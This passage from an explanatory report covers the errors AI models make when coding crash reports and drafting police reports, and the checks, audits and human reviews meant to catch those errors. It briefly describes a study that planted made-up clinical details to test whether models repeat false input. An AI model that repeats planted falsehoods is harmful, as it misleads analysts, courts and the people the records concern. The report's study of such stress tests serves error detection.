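A silent error is a wrong output with no visible sign that it is wrong. A diagram with a car in the wrong lane can look as tidy as a correct one, and a speed based on the wrong frame rate looks as precise as the right speed. To find such errors, someone usually has to check the output against its source record, meaning the police form, photograph, video or recorder file it came from. Different errors need different checks. The examples in the table come from the invented crash, in which the older car (Vehicle 1) skids into the driver's side of the newer one (Vehicle 2).

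| Silent error | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread code | Damage code 11 (left door) becomes 5 (right door) | Put the code next to an image of the box it came from |
| Swapped vehicles | The summary has the newer car skidding into the older one | Compare damage, direction and delta-v between the vehicles |
| Invented detail | The summary mentions rain, which appears nowhere in the file | Require a link to the officer's words |
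| Omission | The summary leaves out the skid | Have someone read the source first and list what matters |
| Missing data filled in | The officer left the lane blank, and the model enters the left lane | Allow "not stated" and reject entries without a link |
| Wrong input repeated | The officer mixed up the vehicle numbers, and the model copies the mistake | Compare with a separate source, such as photographs |
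| Early mistake carried through later steps | A swapped vehicle number leads to the wrong recorder file and then the wrong speed | Check each intermediate result against the original |

### How often models add or drop details

Nobody seems to have measured all of these errors on crash reports. Xu and colleagues cite two rates, both from medicine: 1.47% of sentences were unsupported, and 50% to 82% of outputs repeated a planted false detail.

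In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported every sentence in the note, then whether the note covered every clinically important sentence in the transcript. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support. Omissions were more common, at 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences.

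The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of the unsupported sentences, 44% were major, compared with only 17% of the omissions, so Asgari and colleagues consider an unsupported sentence more likely to cause harm than an omission. But there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major unsupported sentences, so a reviewer who checks only what the model wrote would miss most of the major errors.

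The 1.47% is also at the low end of published hallucination rates, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives as 1.47% to 61.6%. The rate also depends on whether sentences or notes are counted. If each of the 191 unsupported sentences was in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes contained one.

The second rate comes from a test of how models handle false input. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted made-up details in descriptions of patients. The preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks*, describes 300 cases, each with one invented test result, physical sign or illness, and 5,400 outputs from six models. A prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from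 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes this prompt as a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, and quotes one of the researchers as saying it cut errors "nearly in half", although the average fell by only a third.

Setting the models to give their most predictable answer made no significant difference. The models did slightly worse on shorter descriptions, which is a concern for crash narratives that average 35 words. Mixed-up vehicles may also be harder to notice than a made-up illness, because "Vehicle 1" and "Vehicle 2" both normally appear in police reports.

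All the models in those two studies are now old. In the more recent Texas test by Rafe and Das, about 4% of the details Claude Fable 5.1 reported were ones the human coders had not found, and it missed about 2% of the details they had found. The test used yes-or-no questions, so these rates may not apply to a summary in the model's own words.

Other medical studies found errors that would be serious in a crash file. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models summarised reports of treatments to reopen blocked blood vessels. Naming the wrong side accounted for 44.74% of their hallucinations. The suggested explanation is that the models combine sides and vessel names wrongly because the reports repeat them so often. Police narratives repeat vehicle numbers and compass directions in a similar way.

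*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* found events in the wrong order in 2 of 31 summaries. Several times, the model also reported a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A crash summary could similarly turn "the driver was about to brake" into "the driver braked". In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors using AI summaries reported missing information more often than hallucinations, though one summary changed a "moderate" heart condition to "severe".

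Models can invent much more when they work from images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports fabricated findings in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments of medical scans. The rate was still 67.4% when the models also received some information about the patient. The models included Gemini 2.0, which is several generations old, and a scan is much harder to read than a police form.

A raw error rate counts trivial and serious errors alike. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) points out that a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol would affect a clinician's actions very differently. In a crash file, a wrong paint colour will rarely matter but a wrong direction of travel usually will, so an agency should count the two kinds of error separately.

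### Linking each entry to the record

The most direct check is to make the model give the source of each entry. For a narrative, the model returns each code with the officer's exact words. Software then searches the narrative for those words and rejects the entry if they are missing, which catches every invented quotation with almost no added work. A person then decides whether the quotation supports the code.

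The same kind of link works for other records. For a scanned form, it can be the box number and a cropped image of the box. For video, it can be the file name, frame number and stored time, and for a recorder file, the record number and row. The reviewer should open the original through the link, because a model can also miscopy a digit when describing the source.

A real quotation can still be used to support the wrong code, so a person has to judge what it means. Zhang and Chen give the example of a "construction truck", which could lead a simple text search to flag a work zone when the truck was only driving past.

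Links also make it harder for a model to fill in missing data, if "not stated" is allowed as an answer. If the officer left the lane blank, there is nothing to link to, and the software can reject any lane the model enters. Asgari and colleagues added an "unknown" status for missing facts to their instructions and made several style changes. Major hallucinations in 25 notes fell from four to one, and major omissions from 24 to ten. The earlier instructions had already told the model to write "not mentioned" for missing facts, so the new option can't explain all of the improvement.

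In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, AI summaries linked key details to the patient's documents. In a pilot study, doctors who relied on the summaries often finished their chart reviews faster without losing accuracy. Links don't reveal omissions, however, because a fact the model left out has no link.

### A second reading

To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source record. A second reader receives the record and a list of fields, but not the model's output, and fills in the fields independently. Software compares the two sets of answers, and a third person settles any differences by checking the record. For a free-text summary, the second reader lists the important facts in the record, then looks for each one in the summary.

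*Trial Files* used a similar method to check 30 AI summaries of clinical trials. One annotator extracted seven items, such as the sample size, from each published abstract and compared them with the summary. If the abstract did not report an item, that item counted as correct when the summary said it was not reported.

A second reading may not be independent even when the model's answer is hidden. The two researchers who misread case 32548, the three-vehicle crash in Xu and colleagues' study, worked separately but saw the same misleading database label. It would have been better to hide that label from the second reader too.

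### Rules for impossible combinations

Software can check every record for contradictions, including the ones nobody has time to read. A single-vehicle crash can't have two vehicles in contact. A crash coded as "daylight" can't have happened an hour after sunset, and software can check this from the date, time and place. If, according to the narrative, Vehicle 1 hit the side of Vehicle 2, the damage codes should normally show damage to the front of Vehicle 1 and the side of Vehicle 2. This rule would catch swapped damage codes in the invented crash.

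Rafe and Das build a rule of this kind into their questions. Their system uses the answer to a detailed question, such as which drug was involved, only if the model has given a probability above 50% that any drug was involved. They also measure how often, without the rule, the model would have contradicted itself by naming a detail after answering "no" to the first question.

Simple rules can also catch human mistakes. Xu and colleagues say their crashes happened between 2017 and 2022, but they date case 32548 to 27 January 2023. A rule that compared each case's date with the stated range would flag the conflict, though someone would still have to find out which was wrong. In the same case, the database had linked a recorder file to the wrong impact, and a rule that flags any acceleration above 1 g before time zero would have flagged that file.

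Physics provides a stronger rule when both vehicles have recorders. During a short impact, the vehicles push on each other with equal and opposite force, and this force is usually far larger than the friction at the tyres. The changes in their momentum are therefore nearly equal in size. In a collinear crash, where both vehicles move along the same line before and after impact, this gives

m₁ × Δv₁ = m₂ × Δv₂

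where m is mass and Δv is the size of the delta-v. Suppose a 1,500 kg car has a delta-v of 24 km/h. Its momentum changed by 1,500 × 24 = 36,000 kg·km/h, so a 2,000 kg vehicle on the other side should have a delta-v of 36,000 / 2,000 = 18 km/h.

If a model swaps the two recorder files, the 1,500 kg car is assigned a delta-v of 18 km/h and the 2,000 kg car 24 km/h. The products of mass and delta-v should be equal, but they are now 27,000 and 48,000, which differ by a factor of 1.78. That factor is the square of the mass ratio, (2,000 / 1,500)², so the check becomes much weaker as the masses get closer. If each delta-v could be off by 10%, the products from two correct files could differ by up to 22%. Swapping the files of a 1,500 kg car and a 1,600 kg car creates a difference of only 14%, so the swap would pass the check.

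If the two cars have equal masses, swapping their recorder files leaves the products of mass and speed change equal, so this check can't detect the swap. The direction of the speed change can still help in a rear-end crash, where only the struck car speeds up, but not in a head-on crash, where both cars slow down. The check also fails if the model swaps the masses along with the files. Comparing the vehicle identification numbers on the recorder download and the police form would avoid that problem.

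For the comparison to work, the two files must also come from the same impact, and the masses should include passengers and cargo. A car that hits a kerb or a barrier at the same moment exchanges momentum with that too, which can distort the result. When the vehicles meet at an angle, the analyst has to compare the changes in each direction separately. The comparison is not possible in the invented crash, because only the newer car has a recorder.

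### Repeated runs and second models

Running the same model several times is easy, but it detects only answers that change between runs. If a model gets a particular question wrong half the time, five independent runs will produce conflicting answers about 94% of the time. That figure falls to 41% if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and to zero if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

In Xu and colleagues' test without the five written rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the vehicles in five of ten runs of case 21706, so a few repeats would probably have exposed the problem. In case 32548, it chose the wrong recorder file for the struck car in all ten runs, and more runs would only have made the answer look more reliable. Adding the rules fixed both cases.

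A second model would have helped with case 32548, since DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong file only once in ten runs and Grok 3 Mini never did. But in case 12988, also without the rules, Gemini found the right file for the striking car in two of ten runs and Grok in three, while DeepSeek found it every time. In a single round of all three models, Gemini and Grok would both be wrong about 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). If they chose the same wrong file, a majority vote would reject the correct answer. Cases where the models disagree are therefore better sent to a person than decided by majority vote.

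Comparing models' outputs cannot reveal a mistake that all the models make. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of records will both be wrong on only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but if they give the same wrong answers on the same 5%, comparison will catch none of them. Models can make the same errors because they read the same smudged digit, rely on the same misleading label or learned from similar data. Six independent models that were each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong together on about one record in a million, but in Arkansas all six models gave the same crash-manner code, and it differed from the official record, in 1.7% of crashes. Some of those may be errors in the official record, since an officer can code a crash wrongly but describe it correctly in the narrative.

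Asking a language model how confident it is does not reliably reveal errors, because the model usually produces that number as text, like the rest of its answer. Rafe and Das compared stated probabilities with human judgments. One of the two large models they tested was well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time, and the other was not. Jev, which returns probabilities directly, also needed correcting, and adjusting its probabilities with the human labels cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. An agency would therefore need some hand-checked records before using confidence to decide which outputs to review.

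### How mistakes add up

A low error rate per field can still leave errors in a large share of reports. If a report has ten fields, each field is 98% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If each field in a ten-field report is 98% reliable and errors are independent, about 18 reports in 100 would contain at least one wrong field. With 20 fields, about 33 would. To get all ten fields right in 95% of reports, each field would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

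Errors in real reports probably aren't independent, because one bad scan can spoil several fields. With ten fields that are each 98% accurate, the share of fully correct reports could range from 80%, if no two errors fell in the same report, to 98%, if all the errors fell in the same few reports. Assuming independence gives about 82%, close to the worst case.

Errors in a sequence of steps are harder to find because the later steps make the file look consistent. Suppose a model summarizes an officer's narrative and swaps the vehicle numbers. A second model uses that summary to choose a recorder file, and a third writes a report that includes the car's speed from that file. Anyone who checks the report against the summary and the chosen file will find nothing wrong. Checking has to start by comparing the first summary with the officer's narrative. If that summary is wrong, the analyst should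 correct it and rerun every later step, since changing only the final report could leave the wrong recorder file in use.

Adding a step meant to improve accuracy can make outputs worse. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note. Compared with writing the note directly, major hallucinations in 25 notes rose from 4 to 25, and major omissions from 24 to 47. A newer model may handle the extra step better than GPT-4, but any added step needs its own test.

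Tests of one step can also miss errors from the step before. When Xu and colleagues measured the effect of their five rules, they picked one first-stage account of each crash and reused it in every run. This was a reasonable way to isolate the rules, but the resulting 99.7% describes the second stage with a fixed input and does not measure how often a different first-stage account would have caused the system to make an error.

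Old AI output can also enter a new file as evidence. According to HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, Mount Sinai researchers warn that models may amplify errors from human notes or earlier AI output because the models tend to treat confident clinical language as true. AI-written text in a crash file should therefore be labeled so that nobody later mistakes it for the officer's account.

### Checking a random sample

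No agency can check every output by hand, but a random sample can show whether errors are rare. The calculation is the one behind the zero-error limit for recorder files, this time solved for the number of records. If 1% of records are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random records is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

so 299 random records with no errors support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. At Kentucky's pace of about three minutes per narrative for 20 fields, such an audit would take one person about 15 hours. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 records and about 150 hours.

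The agency has to choose the sample size before it starts. If it wants to allow one error and still claim a rate below 1%, it needs 473 records. Checking 299, finding an error and then continuing until the error rate looks better would not give the stated confidence. A zero-error test is also hard to pass, because even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would show at least one error in 78% of 299-record audits.

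The sample must be random, and if the claim is about whole records, it must consist of whole records. Checking ten fields in each of 30 reports gives 300 fields, but they aren't independent, because one bad report can affect several of them. The result also depends on how many errors the reviewers notice. If they notice only 80%, a clean sample of 299 supports an error rate below about 1.25%.

Rare events need separate samples. If 1% of crashes involve a particular factor, a random sample of 299 will contain about three of them, too few to show how well the model finds it. A system that never reported the factor would make only about three errors. Rafe and Das divided Jev's answers into five bands of probability, drew narratives from each, and weighted the results to represent the whole set. An agency could more simply audit the records the model flagged separately from those it did not.

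Rafe and Das also calculate how many flagged records a person would have to read to reach a chosen precision. Their overall figure is 0.8% for a target of 90%. Jev was wrong about seat belts too often for that figure to apply to every field, so the calculation has to be done field by field. For the Arkansas narratives, Bharati and colleagues recommend a new sample of 400 to 600 crashes that deliberately includes cases where all the models abstained, where they agreed with each other but not with the official record, and where they disagreed with each other. Reviewers who had not seen the models' answers would judge how well each narrative supports each code.

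An audit's results apply only to the system that produced the sample. A new model, a changed prompt or a redesigned police form can introduce new errors. Rafe and Das therefore record the model identifier that the service returns with every answer, so they can detect an unannounced version change.

### When the source record is wrong

An output can match its source perfectly and still be false. Zhang and Chen cite a statewide analysis of the "secondary collision" box, which Kentucky officers often misread. Of the crashes marked as secondary in 2015–2017, only 8% to 13% were. A model that copied the box perfectly would score 100% against the form, but about nine in ten of its "yes" answers would be wrong. The state had added a help prompt for the box in 2013, which evidently did not solve the problem.

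Rafe and Das conclude from earlier research that coded fields in official crash records miss a factor far more often than they record one that did not occur. Police files also omit some injured people who appear in hospital records, and Zhang and Chen cite a review that found particularly large gaps for pedestrians and cyclists. Records can leave out alcohol too, which went unmentioned in 30% to 50% of serious crashes in some US states.

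These omissions make a blank box much weaker evidence than a ticked one. Suppose alcohol played a part in 20 of 100 serious crashes, and officers left it out of eight of those reports. Eight of the 88 reports that don't mention alcohol, or about 9%, would then be wrong. A model that coded all 88 as "no alcohol" would match every report but be wrong about eight crashes. "Not recorded" would be more accurate, though the database may not offer that code.

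Changes in record-keeping can also be mistaken for changes in crashes. In Texas, the share of crash records with an empty narrative fell from 8.24% in 2017 to zero in 2025. If officers mentioned an event in a fixed share of written narratives, a model's count of that event would rise by about 9% over those years even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

Comparing the narrative with the boxes on the same form can expose clerical errors, but it is a weak test of what happened. If the same officer filled in both, a mistaken belief about the crash could appear in each. Better evidence comes from sources the officer did not write, such as photographs, blood tests, hospital files, weather data or a recorder download. These can also have wrong labels, as a recorder file did in case 32548. When two sources conflict, the analyst should keep both values and note the source of each, because overwriting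 one would remove the only sign that something was wrong.

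## Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured how well people catch errors in AI crash reconstructions. The analysts who scored 92.31% on the hard recorder cases worked out the answers themselves, with no AI output to check. The closest evidence comes from police officers reviewing AI-drafted incident reports and from doctors whom researchers showed deliberately wrong suggestions. Both groups catch some errors but accept many that the evidence in front of them contradicts.

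### How AI drafts a police report

The best-studied tool is Draft One, made by Axon, a large American supplier of police body cameras. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Software transcribes the camera's audio, and the officer enters basics such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. A language model (ChatGPT 4 at the time) uses these and Axon's instructions to write a narrative in a standard order. Axon says the draft can contain gaps for the officer to fill in and deliberate mistakes to correct. The officer then edits the text and confirms under oath that it is accurate.

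The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes other products, including some that work from facts the officer types in and some that interview the officer aloud. Some tools that use body-camera recordings analyse the video as well as the sound.

Audio alone is poorly suited to documenting crashes. In the invented crash, the most useful evidence is the 30 m of skid marks, the crushed door and the places where the cars stopped, none of which an audio recording captures. An audio-based draft would include the skid marks only if somebody mentioned them near the microphone. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, made the same point about anything an officer sees but doesn't say. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, also cites customer reports that Axon's product does worse on traffic accidents,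 long interviews and pursuits, and in noisy places.

### Errors that officers have caught

Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, recount an example that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Police were testing Draft One on an old case involving someone with a hidden firearm. According to the draft, this person had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera footage the woman said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error by reviewing the footage, but the false sentence would have seemed plausible to anyone who read only the report. A crash report could just as easily reverse a driver's statement, "I didn't see the other car."

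Reviewers can spot some errors without checking the footage. In Heber City, Utah, a draft report said an officer had turned into a frog because the microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) retells that story and summarises a Forbes investigation of Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in details such as names and addresses. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested it for seven months. Officers complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when people stated them clearly on camera. One wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the errors. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

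The Lafayette officers were evidently checking, though the frequent errors gave them good reason to. These stories can't provide a detection rate because they leave out the errors that everybody missed. Finding those errors would require comparing drafts with final reports and footage, but the EFF found no meaningful way to audit how officers use Draft One.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

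If checking an AI draft takes as long as writing the report, a busy officer has a reason to check less. In 2024, Adams and colleagues tested whether the AI tool Draft One saves time for patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use it and 43 to write as usual, and compared how long 755 reports took from opening to submission. Officers were told repeatedly in training to verify the drafts.

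The AI group took 29.7 minutes less per report on average, but the standard error was 39.6 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower, which is too wide to show whether the AI saved time. Adams and colleagues call the study well powered, but they had planned for a standard deviation of about 47 minutes. In the trial it exceeded 500, presumably because some officers left reports open for hours or days.

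Their extra analyses are more informative. Excluding the longest 5% of reports, the AI group was 2.9 minutes slower, with an interval from about 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. Reports in that analysis took about 47 minutes, so a large time saving is very unlikely. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer who reported an 82% time saving.

Officers in Manchester spent much of their time removing irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts missing from the drafts, according to Techdirt. This is good evidence that they were reviewing the drafts, but it doesn't show how many errors they left in. Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led the trial, says in RTI International's podcast transcript *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers who used the tool still believed it had saved them time. The sergeant in the frog story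 likewise says the software saves him six to eight hours a week. A department that relied on its officers' impressions could expect time savings that it would get only if they checked the drafts less.

Clinicians show a similar pattern with AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. The drafts did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

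### What supervisors notice

In police departments, the supervisor who approves a report provides a second check for mistakes. Adams et al. ran an experiment with 92 officers of at least sergeant rank, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. These reviewers gave 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, and the reviewers did not know which.

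The reviewers did no better than chance at identifying those 20. They nevertheless rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). In the ACLU's account of the study, Adams describes the difference as a drop from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile, or about a third of a standard deviation. But the reviewers approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

The supervisors withheld approval in nearly four out of five ratings. They had a lower opinion of the AI-assisted reports and rated them as less complete, which makes sense for drafts based on transcripts, but this made no visible difference to how often they approved them.

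The accuracy result is less certain than it may look. It was one of six measures, and if AI assistance affected none of them, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one of six independent comparisons falling below p = 0.05. All six estimates were worse for the AI-assisted reports. Adams et al. calculate a 3.1% probability of that happening by chance, but they treat the six measures as independent, and a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several at once.

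The approval result is imprecise too. If the ratings were spread evenly, about 88 concerned AI-assisted reports, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of up to about ten percentage points. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seems to an experienced reader, which is different from finding its errors. If a report describes a threat that never happened, a supervisor who hasn't seen the footage has no reason to doubt it.

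Axon, which sells Draft One, tested its own product in a blinded comparison in which two experts rated each narrative from 1 to 5. According to Adams and colleagues, the Draft One reports had better terminology and coherence and similar completeness. The comparison measured ratings rather than whether reviewers caught mistakes.

### How a wrong draft can change what the reviewer remembers

An officer who attended the crash should be better at checking a draft report than a supervisor, because the officer can compare it with memory, but reading the draft can alter that memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested this with 432 people. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false details.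 They then took memory tests and gave their impressions of what had happened.

The false details significantly impaired the participants' memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Spearing and colleagues tried two safeguards: having people look for errors in the report, and having them watch the body-camera footage. The preprint, *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception*, calls the safeguards "largely effective". In a conference poster presented in May 2026, Spearing and colleagues claim only "partial protection", which is the safer reading.

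The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was at the scene would probably have a stronger memory of it. The participants were more like a crash analyst, who typically knows a case only from the file. If an analyst reads the narrative one day and checks an AI summary from memory the next, the summary may partly replace the analyst's memory of the narrative, so the analyst would need to open the narrative again.

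In RTI International's podcast, Adams and Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argue that officers who only review a draft will remember the event less well months later than officers who wrote the report themselves. This is their professional judgment, with some support from research on memory, and the Manchester trial did not test it.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. A person may act on a wrong answer that other evidence contradicts, or may fail to look for something because the machine didn't flag it. Both can happen to a competent reviewer who is trying to do the job properly.

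*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested score that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
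|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. They could see the mammogram throughout, so showing the source record on the same screen as the AI's answer does not guarantee that reviewers will compare the two. Comparing a damage code with the box on a police form is much easier than judging a mammogram, but reading a crash sketch or deciding which recorder file belongs to the first impact is probably closer to the radiologists' task.

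Reviewers have done better in other fields. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. Detection rates evidently vary too much between tasks to apply a figure from medicine directly to crash reports.

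An ordinary database can mislead crash analysts in much the same way. In case 32548, the three-vehicle crash that Xu and colleagues studied, a wrong label apparently misled both researchers.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each record, 5% of records are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of those. The reviewer then catches one error for every 33 records, or about every 100 minutes. If only 0.5% of records are wrong, the same reviewer catches one about every 17 hours. After two working days without finding anything, most people will start to skim. This is fairly reasonable from the reviewer's point of view, because nearly every careful check has turned out to be unnecessary and nobody tells the reviewer about the errors they missed.

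*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals and found that users of AI drafting tools checked an average of 70% of the drafted content. Those who trusted the tools more checked less of it, and those who had already seen errors checked more. The survey could not determine whether people were sensibly skipping safe passages or had grown complacent. If seeing errors does make people check more, a tool that rarely makes errors will weaken the habit of checking.

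Quinn expects the same in policing, where officers will watch a new tool closely at first and then get comfortable with it. None of these studies varied the error rate and measured how detection changed, so the size of the effect in crash work is unknown.

### How many errors remain after review

If a share e of records is wrong, and reviewers catch and correct a share d of the wrong ones, the share still wrong afterwards is

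e × (1 − d)

If 5% of records are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 2% of records stay wrong after review (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). Out of 10,000 records, 500 start out wrong, reviewers correct 300, and 200 stay wrong. The 60% is an assumption. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate of 19.8%, about 400 would stay wrong, and at the 75% rate from the heart traces, 125 would.

The detection rate depends on whether reviewers look at the faulty entry, recognise the error and correct it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags for them. If reviewers read only 70% of the content, as in the healthcare survey, and corrected 80% of the errors in that part, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, leaving 220 wrong records.

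Reviewers can also change correct entries to wrong ones. If they did this to 1% of the 9,500 correct records, they would add 95 errors, and the total after review would rise from 200 to 295.

A better model changes both e and d, in opposite directions if reviewers become less careful. The detection rates in this table are invented to show how e and d combine.

| Records wrong before review | Errors caught | Records still wrong per 10,000 |
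|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 200 |
| 4% | 60% | 160 |
| 4% | 40% | 240 |
| 3% | 40% | 180 |
| 3% | 20% | 240 |
| 1% | 20% | 80 |
| 1% | 0% | 100 |

If a new model lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%, but reviewers catch only 40% of the errors instead of 60%, the error rate in the final database rises from 2% to 2.4%. To keep it at 2%, reviewers would have to catch half of the errors at a 4% error rate, or a third at 3%. If the model's error rate before review is below 2%, the final database will have fewer errors than before however few the reviewers catch, provided they don't add errors of their own.

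However, the count gives every error the same weight. A better model may stop making obvious errors, such as writing that an officer turned into a frog, but still occasionally leave out the word "no". The remaining errors could then be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. An agency should run the calculation separately for errors that could change a speed or a finding of fault.

Reviewers also spend more time per correction when errors are rarer and they catch a smaller share of them. At three minutes each, reviewing 10,000 records takes 500 hours. If 5% of the records are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct 300, at 100 minutes each. If 1% are wrong and reviewers catch 20%, they correct only 20, at 25 hours each. Most of that time would be better spent reviewing fewer records more carefully.

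People also make errors when they write without AI, and a fair comparison has to count those too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who rated summaries of simulated patient records identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written ones and 12 in those by other clinicians. In one of the 11, the AI invented a reason for raising a drug dose, writing that the patient's diabetes was getting worse. The rater caught the error by going back to the full record, which showed that the relevant blood test hadn't been done yet.

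### Review designs that improve detection

Both safeguards that Spearing and colleagues tested could be adapted to crash files. The software could prompt an analyst to list the errors in a summary instead of approving it, with the police form and photographs open beside it. For video, the analyst would watch the clip again before accepting a description of it.

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes is cheaper and seems to help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who were warned later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. These figures count people who noticed any errors, so they don't show how many errors each person caught. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

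In RTI International's podcast, Adams suggests another approach, in which officers begin with their own notes, an outline or a dictated account, have the model turn that into a draft, and then read and edit every sentence. At the invented crash, the officer would note the skid marks and the damaged door before seeing any draft, so their absence from the draft would stand out. Nobody has yet compared the error rates of the two approaches, but this one at least lets the officer check the draft against a record the model did not write.

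Software can also direct reviewers to the entries most likely to be wrong. In the food-assistance simulation, reviewers work through specific flags, at an assumed five minutes each, starting with the categories that have caused the largest payment errors. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) proposes a related approach for crash data, in which a model defers some of its predictions to human review. With both approaches, more of the records that reviewers see are wrong, which should also help keep them alert. But reviewers may then ignore unflagged records and miss errors the model made with confidence, unless somebody also reads a random sample.

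Adams et al. conclude that agencies shouldn't count on supervisors to recognise AI writing or catch its effects on quality without retraining. Supervisors need a different task. They could pick three facts from each crash report, such as the direction of each car and the point of impact, and check them against the photographs. This takes longer than reading for style, but it would test accuracy directly.

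An agency can measure its own detection rate by planting errors. It takes records whose correct values it knows, changes some of them, mixes them into the normal queue and counts how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 24 of 40, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of about 15 percentage points. In the example with 5% of records wrong, between about 125 and 275 of every 10,000 records would still be wrong after review. Planting 400 errors would narrow the margin to about five points.

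Planted errors also give reviewers something to find. If one record in 200 has a real error and the agency plants an error in one of every 20, a reviewer will see about ten planted errors for each real one. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own mistakes. An absurd sentence in a draft tests only whether the officer read it, while a damage code of 5 in place of 11 tests whether anyone looked at the form. The agency also has to log every planted value and restore the original before the record leaves the queue, or the test will put errors into the database.

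## AI-assisted reconstructions as evidence in court

An AI error that reviewers miss can enter a court case in a police report, an expert's opinion, or an exhibit such as a diagram or video. American courts have demanding tests for expert evidence, and several of the systems described so far would probably fail them. But most cases end before a judge applies those tests, and the tests do not clearly cover AI output presented without an expert.

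### How AI output reaches a court

Suppose the driver of the newer car in the invented crash sues the driver of the older one, and a model that helped fill in the police form entered damage code 5 instead of 11. The police report is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it says. Federal courts make an exception for public records. In civil cases, it covers an officer's own observations and the findings of an official investigation, unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy. Prosecutors can't use the exception to prove an officer's observations against a defendant, and some states bar crash reports from trials altogether.

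The officer therefore often testifies in person, perhaps after rereading the report. The opposing lawyer can ask whether the officer compared the code with the car, but the officer can't explain why the model produced 5. The lawyer can normally obtain the final report and photographs, but can obtain the model's first draft only if the police kept it.

A reconstructionist who used the model answers questions about it. In federal civil cases, experts who write a report for the court must disclose the facts and data they considered, and the other side can question them under oath before trial. The same rules protect drafts of the expert's report from disclosure, so lawyers may disagree about whether a saved exchange with a chatbot is a draft or data. In federal criminal cases, each side can usually demand the bases for the other's expert opinions but can't normally question the expert before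 trial.

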